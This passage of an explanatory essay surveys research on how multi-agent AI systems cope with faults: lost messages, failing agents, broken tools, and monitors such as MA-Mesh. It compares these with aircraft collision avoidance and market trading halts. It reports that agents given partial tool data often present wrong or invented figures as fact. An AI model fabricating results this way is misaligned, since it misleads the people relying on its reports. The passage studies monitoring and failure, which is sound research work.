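The choice of tasks may have widened the gap between the hierarchical teams and the others. Faulty agents lowered performance by 22.56 points in programming but only 4.70 in translation. Both hierarchical teams did all four kinds of task, while one of the two chains and one of the two flat teams did only programming. The faulty agents also had different jobs. In the chains, the faulty agent wrote the code. In one of the hierarchies, it was one of two debaters, and a judge saw both sides. Having a second answer available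 could explain that team's better result as well as the hierarchy could.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a different ranking in more than 29,000 runs in which messages between agents were deliberately lost, delayed or damaged. Flat teams completed 53.0 percent of tasks despite the faults, chains 3.3 percent and hierarchies 3.2 percent. Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from runs where the fault hit the last handover, when one agent passes its evidence to the agent that checks it or decides. In a flat team, the receiving agent could often get the evidence another way. When the fault hit an earlier message, the three structures differed by less than 0.7 percentage points.

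Both results make sense if a team's protection comes from having a second source for whatever the fault removes. Zhou and colleagues also tested a way of recovering lost evidence, but it failed when the same fault affected every route to that evidence, just as backups fail when they share a weakness.

### Replacing agents that fail

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies: an instruction that lets agents challenge one another's work, and an extra agent that inspects and corrects messages. Together, the remedies recovered up to 96.4 percent of the lost performance in the two most fragile teams. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) then tested both remedies and their own system against harsher faults.

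MA-Mesh attaches a monitor to every agent, and all messages pass through the monitors. Each monitor checks the work of selected other agents against what its own agent needs from them. A programmer agent's monitor might check whether a design is complete enough to build. If the work falls short, the monitor sends it back with comments. If an agent fails repeatedly or doesn't answer in time, a separate agent creates a replacement with the same role and revised instructions.

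Lee and colleagues tested three kinds of fault, separately and all together. They stopped each agent with a probability of 30 percent, scrambled the instructions of a fifth of the agents, or scrambled the output of a fifth. Scrambling meant shuffling the words, deleting 60 percent of them or replacing 60 percent with random characters. The table shows the share of interface-building tasks that each of four systems completed. MetaGPT is a simulated software company, and EvoMAC revises its agents' instructions and connections as it works.

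| System | No faults | Agents stopped | Instructions scrambled | Outputs scrambled | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 70.5% | 7.4% | 21.6% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Challenges and inspector | 68.1% | 4.5% | 19.3% | 47.4% | 1.6% |
| EvoMAC | 72.8% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 63.7% | 24.4% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% | 65.3% | 67.9% | 65.7% |

MA-Mesh kept 94 percent of its normal performance when agents stopped, while MetaGPT kept about 10 percent. But MetaGPT has no way to replace a stopped agent, so any rule that restarted one would probably have closed part of the gap. The paper's main claim is an average lead of 32.5 points over the challenges and inspector, which the paper calls the strongest rival. On these tasks EvoMAC was much stronger when agents stopped, and comparing MA-Mesh with EvoMAC instead cuts its lead from 67 points to 23.

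On website-building tasks with all three faults, the full system completed 49.8 percent. It completed 4.1 percent without replacement and 17.6 percent without checks by colleagues, so both parts contributed.

The injected faults were also fairly easy to notice. A stopped agent gives no answer, and MA-Mesh detected every stopped agent. Instructions missing most of their words are easier to notice than a plausible wrong number. In a separate test with failing or unreliable tools, MA-Mesh's success rate fell from 32.7 to about 28 percent, and it beat the challenges and inspector by only 4.5 points on average.

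Lee and colleagues tested their own system, mostly on one small model, GPT-4.1 mini. They chose the faults and lengthened the programming tasks themselves. However, they also tested it on a cloud testbed with overloaded processors, slow disks and network faults, where it completed 56 to 61 percent of tasks, compared with 34 to 48 percent for the challenges and inspector.

### When the tools break

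*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested how agents cope when a file, database or web service fails. The researchers gave four models 30 tasks and injected nine kinds of fault, in 2,100 runs. Each task had another route to the answer. They classified each result as a correct answer, an honest failure, or a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presented as fact.

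| Fault | Correct | Wrong, stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Tool returns malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Tool takes too long | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Tool denies permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Agents seldom recovered from a denied permission, but they usually reported the failure. Partial data did more harm because it looked complete. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales file, and the agent gave total revenue as $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

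Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that runs on a stronger model and uses ordinary code to check the agent's figures against what the tools returned. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent, and wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. When data was missing, wrong answers stated as fact fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. The monitor starts work after an error appears, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with missing data. Its check also can't detect that a tool returned only half the rows, because the agent's sum will match the rows it received.

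Agents may be better at repairing faults than at recognising them. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks that involved faulty tools but could still be solved. The best model solved 51.3 percent. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 points lower with the faults than without them. When the researchers briefly told an agent what was wrong after it had failed, it recovered 60 to 80 percent of the loss. Ten extra rounds of work without that information added only 3.5 to 11.5 points.

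*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic mix of faults, based on those reported in 57,240 discussions from public software projects that connect tools to AI models. The tests used two sizes of one open model. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but agents still finished 88 to 97 percent of their runs, so a company that counted only finished runs would have missed most of the damage.

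The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its score under faults than the 20-billion-parameter model. The estimate is imprecise, so size may still help modestly. About 91 percent of the faults were permanent, partly because people are more likely to report a fault that persists. These faults may have made some tasks impossible, which would explain part of the fall in scores.

### The aircraft that pulls itself up

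The US Air Force has a longer record with Auto GCAS, its system for keeping fighters from hitting the ground. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014. According to Air Force statistics, crashes in which pilots flew a controllable aircraft into the ground accounted for 26 percent of F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

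In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived toward the ground until its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it up. Cases like this are unusually good evidence that the system prevents crashes, because an unconscious pilot cannot recover from a dive and the flight recorder shows where the aircraft was heading. The evidence is weaker if the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later.

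The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would soon switch off a system that often interrupted them, so it acts at the last moment, when a pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so already. Public accounts describe the saves in detail but contain much less about false activations, so an outsider can't calculate how many unnecessary manoeuvres the Air Force accepts for each pilot saved.

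Auto GCAS also solves an easier problem than most safeguards for AI. Engineers can predict an aircraft's path a few seconds ahead, one manoeuvre suits nearly every case, and the terrain does not change in response to the system.

### Halting a market

Traders respond to safeguards. If they expect an exchange to halt trading after a large fall, they may hurry to sell before the halt starts. Economists call this the magnet effect because the price seems drawn towards the level that triggers the halt.

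On October 27, 1997, US exchanges used their market-wide halt for the first time. When trading resumed after 30 minutes, prices fell to the second limit in about 25 minutes, and the market closed for the day. SEC staff later reported that some traders had rushed to sell before the second halt.

China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5 percent and an end to the day's trading after a fall of 7 percent. The market reached both limits on the first day and again on the fourth, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Only two percentage points separated the limits, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had reason to fear that the second would stop them from selling. Chinese shares might have fallen sharply that week even without the rule.

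*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, shows in a mathematical model how a rule that halts trading when prices fall to a set limit can make a halt more likely, even if every trader is rational. Some investors want to reduce their risk as prices fall. A halt would stop them from selling, so they sell earlier, which makes the price more volatile near the limit and more likely to reach it.

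Other evidence is more favourable. US exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, each time after a fall of 7 percent, and prices never reached the next limit of 13 percent. A working group led by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts worked as intended and calmed the market. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved without it. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit moves to a short auction instead of being halted.

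Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) compared similar price movements in individual US shares with and without a trading pause. Pauses helped traders find a new price, but afterwards prices were more volatile and the gap between offers to buy and sell was wider. The researchers also found that the mere possibility of a pause changed how traders behaved. The best design may therefore depend on whether the main aim is to interrupt a cascade or to keep trading cheap and steady.

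### What protection costs

Some safeguards slow a system down a great deal. In an unreviewed preprint, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) studied agents that crash or lose the reply after changing a record. An agent that tries again may make the change twice. A full set of safeguards reduced repeated changes from 117 in 200 trials to none, but the system did only about a seventh as much work in the same time. The safeguards also required a record of every action, so when Xu made the record-keeping fail, 75 of 100 trials ended without a clear result.

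A much simpler safeguard, which refused any action without valid permission, blocked all 100 unauthorised actions with no measured loss of speed. Companies can therefore save a lot by measuring each safeguard separately before adopting the whole set.

Whether a safeguard is worth using also depends on how common faults are. Suppose it lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points on ordinary tasks and raises it by 60 points on tasks with a fault. It improves the average success rate only if more than about 3 percent of tasks have a fault. A company might still want it for rarer faults if those faults could do serious harm.

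False alarms are another drawback. Kaynar and colleagues first built a monitor that simply prompted a model to judge whether an answer looked invented. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 blocked wrong answers and 39 blocked correct ones. The later version let agents revise and resubmit after a veto, but one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, still gave 5.7 points fewer correct answers, along with 6.9 points fewer wrong answers stated as fact.

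Fault-injection tests can make alarms look more accurate than they will be in use, because faults are more common in the tests. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of runs without a fault. If half the runs in a test of 1,000 contain a fault, it raises 450 correct alarms and five false ones. If one run in 1,000 contains a fault in use, it raises nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones over 10,000 runs, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. Staff who see mostly false alarms will probably stop reading them.

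Extra parts can also fail. MA-Mesh's monitors and the agent that creates replacements accounted for about a third of its spending on models, and Lee and colleagues assume that these parts never fail. If any monitor's failure stops the work, each added monitor makes a stoppage more likely, just as each added agent in a team does. More elaborate agents are also not always more robust. Kaynar and colleagues cite *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which found that an agent designed to reflect on its own mistakes handled combined faults less well than a simpler one.

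People may also take more risks when they feel protected. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. Drivers with the new brakes drove more aggressively, and their accident rate was no lower. Such effects do not always cancel the benefit, and seat belts have saved many lives despite similar worries. A company might likewise give an AI agent wider permissions because a monitor is checking its actions. A test that keeps the permissions fixed would not reveal this added risk.

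### Faults that the tests leave out

Engineers can inject only the faults they think of. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on thousands of real reports, but their tool cannot cut off part of a response, so the mix left out one of the worst faults. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, partial data led to wrong answers stated as fact more often than any other fault did.

Combinations of faults are even harder to cover. Thirty kinds of fault form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, not counting differences in when each fault starts or how long it lasts. The Three Mile Island accident happened only because several faults occurred together. Lee and colleagues combined their three kinds of fault, but a real system has many more.

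The second gap is faults that produce no warning. Most fallbacks, such as replacing the agent or asking it to try again, start only when something detects a problem. Zhou and colleagues found no immediate sign of trouble in 20.7 percent of the failures for which they had full records. For messages that arrived with part of their content missing, the figure was 76.2 percent.

Failures can be hard to interpret even when researchers inject the fault themselves. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents false information, such as a message that a flight change had succeeded when it hadn't. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it. The agent saw that evidence before first using the false information in only 17 of these runs, and afterwards in the other 27. Counting all 44 as ignored warnings would overstate that problem more than twofold.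 The agents in the 27 runs need a check before they act, while those in the 17 need to make better use of evidence they have already seen.

The tests also tend to treat giving up as safe. An agent that reports "the data is unavailable" gets credit for an honest failure, which is reasonable for a sales report. But if an agent controls a patient's ventilator, either stopping or continuing with wrong data could kill the patient. Engineers can practise handling such failures in a simulator, as pilots do, but the simulator contains only the dangers its designers put in.
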